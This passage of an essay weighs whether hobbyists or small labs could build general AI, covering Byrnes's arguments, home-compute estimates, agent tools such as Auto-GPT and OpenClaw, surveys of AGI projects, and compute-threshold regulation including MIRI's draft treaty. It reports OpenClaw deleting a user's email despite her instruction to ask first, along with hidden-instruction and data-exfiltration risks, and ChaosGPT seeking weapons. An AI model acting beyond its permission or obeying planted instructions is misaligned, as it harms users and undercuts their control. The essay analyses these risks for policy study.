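The two fastest rates imply that a home machine could already train a model with GPT-4's abilities. Someone could test this with about $6,700 of rented computing, but a failure might only mean that they lacked the data and techniques that companies keep secret. For someone working from published methods, a wait of around ten years seems more likely. GPT-4's abilities will be old by then, so matching them will not make anyone the first to build an AGI.

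### Byrnes's brain in a basement

All these figures are for language models. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argued that such models will never become general minds and that a different method could succeed with very little hardware. He believes intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has found yet.

Byrnes's evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, which is small, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, repeats much the same structure about 100 million times. Byrnes thinks it uses a single learning method and starts out knowing almost nothing. People used it to invent farming and rockets, which evolution had not prepared them for.

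He estimated that a machine using this method could learn to think at a human level and speed on about one gaming graphics card. He thought that once the method did anything impressive, up to 30 person-years of further work, over two years at most, would make it far superhuman, even if the program did not improve itself. He contrasted those 30 person-years with the millions that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, assumed for the same step.

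If Byrnes is right, large companies gain little advantage from their data centres. He expected that tens of thousands of groups and individuals could train a general intelligence once the method was known. He also thought that researchers who test small models and publish the results were already doing the dangerous work, and that asking governments to regulate them was hopeless. Some of these researchers agree with campaigners that language models are dangerous, but they present their own work as the safer alternative.

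Byrnes expected people to ask why nobody had found the method already. He conceded that hugely profitable ideas rarely go unnoticed for years, but gave a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, but a short proof may still exist.

The brain is good evidence that a learning method can be general without being trained on most of the internet. It is much weaker evidence about how many graphics cards general intelligence would need, because nobody knows how much of the brain's activity a computer would have to reproduce. The small size of the genome doesn't settle this either, because a short program can take an enormous amount of computing to run, and a brain needs years of experience before it can do science.

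Judging by Byrnes's estimates, training would also require more than a home computer. He expected the new method to need a thousandth as much training as the language models of 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year, and a thousandth of its training would take the assumed home machine about six years. Finishing in the couple of weeks Byrnes expected would require about 165 such machines. A small company could easily afford that many, but most hobbyists would struggle to.

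Byrnes's later work on language models gives his view some support. He thought that, apart from the Transformer and one correction to how people scaled it up, better learning methods had made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. He inferred that once people have the right basic idea, they quickly get close to the best possible efficiency. A new method might then become cheap to train almost as soon as it worked. But he called the comparison weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether anyone will find the method.

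*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes the related assumption that machines could easily use hardware much more efficiently than brains do. If they can't, a program that reached human level would have less room to improve itself. This would weaken the case for a sudden takeoff but would not stop an amateur from reaching human level.

### Building on other people's models

Most hobbyists have stopped trying to train an AI from scratch. They now write programs that send requests to a language model someone else has trained, which costs them cents instead of millions of dollars.

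In the spring of 2023, the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima released an early example, a short program called BabyAGI. The user gave it an objective and a first task. The program sent the task to OpenAI's model, stored the answer, then asked the model to suggest new tasks and put them in order. It repeated this until the user stopped it. At about the same time, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a similar program that could also search the web and save files.

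Both programs attracted much attention, and both tended to wander off the task or repeat themselves. Within weeks, an anonymous user told a version of Auto-GPT, which he called ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but it did no known damage. The program's limited abilities were reassuring, but its user's behavior was alarming. Safety arguments usually assume a well-meaning builder who makes a mistake, whereas this user chose a murderous goal as a joke or a provocation.

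OpenClaw was far more useful. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it under another name in November 2025, and it became very popular early in 2026. People run it on their own computers and send it instructions through messaging apps. It can read email, control a web browser and run commands, and users choose which language model directs these actions.

Security researchers warned that OpenClaw might follow instructions that a stranger had hidden in an email or a web page. Researchers at Cisco, a networking company, tested one add-on and found that it secretly sent the user's data to an outside server. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, reported that OpenClaw had started deleting her email even though she had told it to ask first. She had to run to her computer to stop it. She thought OpenClaw had lost her instruction when it condensed a long conversation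 to save space.

Yue's case is a small example of an unintended change in a program's goals. A routine step removed the rule that mattered, without anyone rewriting the goals. Yue noticed quickly and could still stop the program, so the case also supports Goertzel's view that people can learn from failures while programs are weak.

None of these programmers had created the intelligence that their programs used. A company can withdraw its model, which stops any program that depends on it until the user finds another model, and it can watch for dangerous requests. Neither safeguard applies if the user runs a freely downloadable model at home.

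These programs let a hobbyist do harm with abilities he could never have afforded to create. However, in the known cases from 2026 where AI agents reached real systems without permission, the agents came from large companies.

### How many projects are trying

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, made the most systematic attempt to count projects that aim to build AGI. His 2017 survey found 45 in 30 countries. Most were small or medium-sized, and the three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European research programme. A 2020 update by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum listed 72 active projects in 37 countries.

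The two figures do not reliably measure growth, because the second survey could include projects that the first had missed. Both surveys relied on public information, so they would miss a person working quietly at home. They also excluded programs with narrower aims, and so would leave out many of the open-source AI projects Murray counted in 2001.

If each of 72 projects had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 0.007 per cent. For a thousand projects, it would be 0.1 per cent. But the chance for each project is a guess, so the surveys are more useful for showing how uneven the field was. A regulator who watched only the three largest projects would have overseen most of the funding but very few of the builders.

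### Rules for large developers and limits on small clusters

Existing laws mostly take that approach. According to Epoch AI, the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Epoch AI says some regulations use a lower threshold of 10^23, which is still about 30 times what the assumed home machine could do in a year.

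Such thresholds spare hobbyists a lot of paperwork, and they make sense while dangerous abilities require expensive training. But they become less suitable as training gets more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a model as capable as GPT-4 would fall below the European threshold after about eight months. Meanwhile, large companies are training more and more models above it. Epoch AI warned that regulators would have to deal with a growing number of models or raise the threshold. Raising it would exempt even more of the efficiently trained models.

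Rules based on computing power would fail more suddenly if software could improve itself without better hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that hardware limits would then no longer prevent very rapid progress, and that safeguards could quickly become inadequate. Ho countered that if the best improvements work only at a large scale, even automated researchers may need much more computing power to use them, and a small project would run into this limit first.

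MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, wanted much tighter limits. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Governments would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility that inspectors could check. Sixteen such chips cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect university departments and small companies as well as the largest ones.

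The limits are fairly consistent with each other for language models. If an H100 does the work of four home machines, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a builder who stayed below the cluster limit could hardly break the ban by accident. He could still try to secretly combine many small clusters, and in April 2026 MIRI published a study of whether such covert training could undermine international restrictions.

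Even these limits would not prevent Byrnes's scenario. The same 16 chips could perform a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4 in about five weeks. The builder would have to report a run of that size, but inspectors would not be monitoring the cluster. A method that needed only a year on a home computer would fall below every threshold in the draft.

MIRI's researchers therefore also proposed restricting research that would make AI training more efficient. This proposal goes much further than limiting hardware, because governments would have to control what people study and publish. Controlling research alone would probably not work either. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that efficiency can keep improving as long as people are free to use more computing power, since some known methods work better at larger scale.

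The case for MIRI's limits depends on how likely a small project is to cause a catastrophe, and how soon. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about small-scale progress, governments could probably monitor the large data centres for years before home machines became a concern. If Byrnes is right, there might be no useful warning between a harmless demonstration and a dangerous machine. But enforcing the limits would then require inspectors to find one small cluster among tens of thousands, and he doubted they could.
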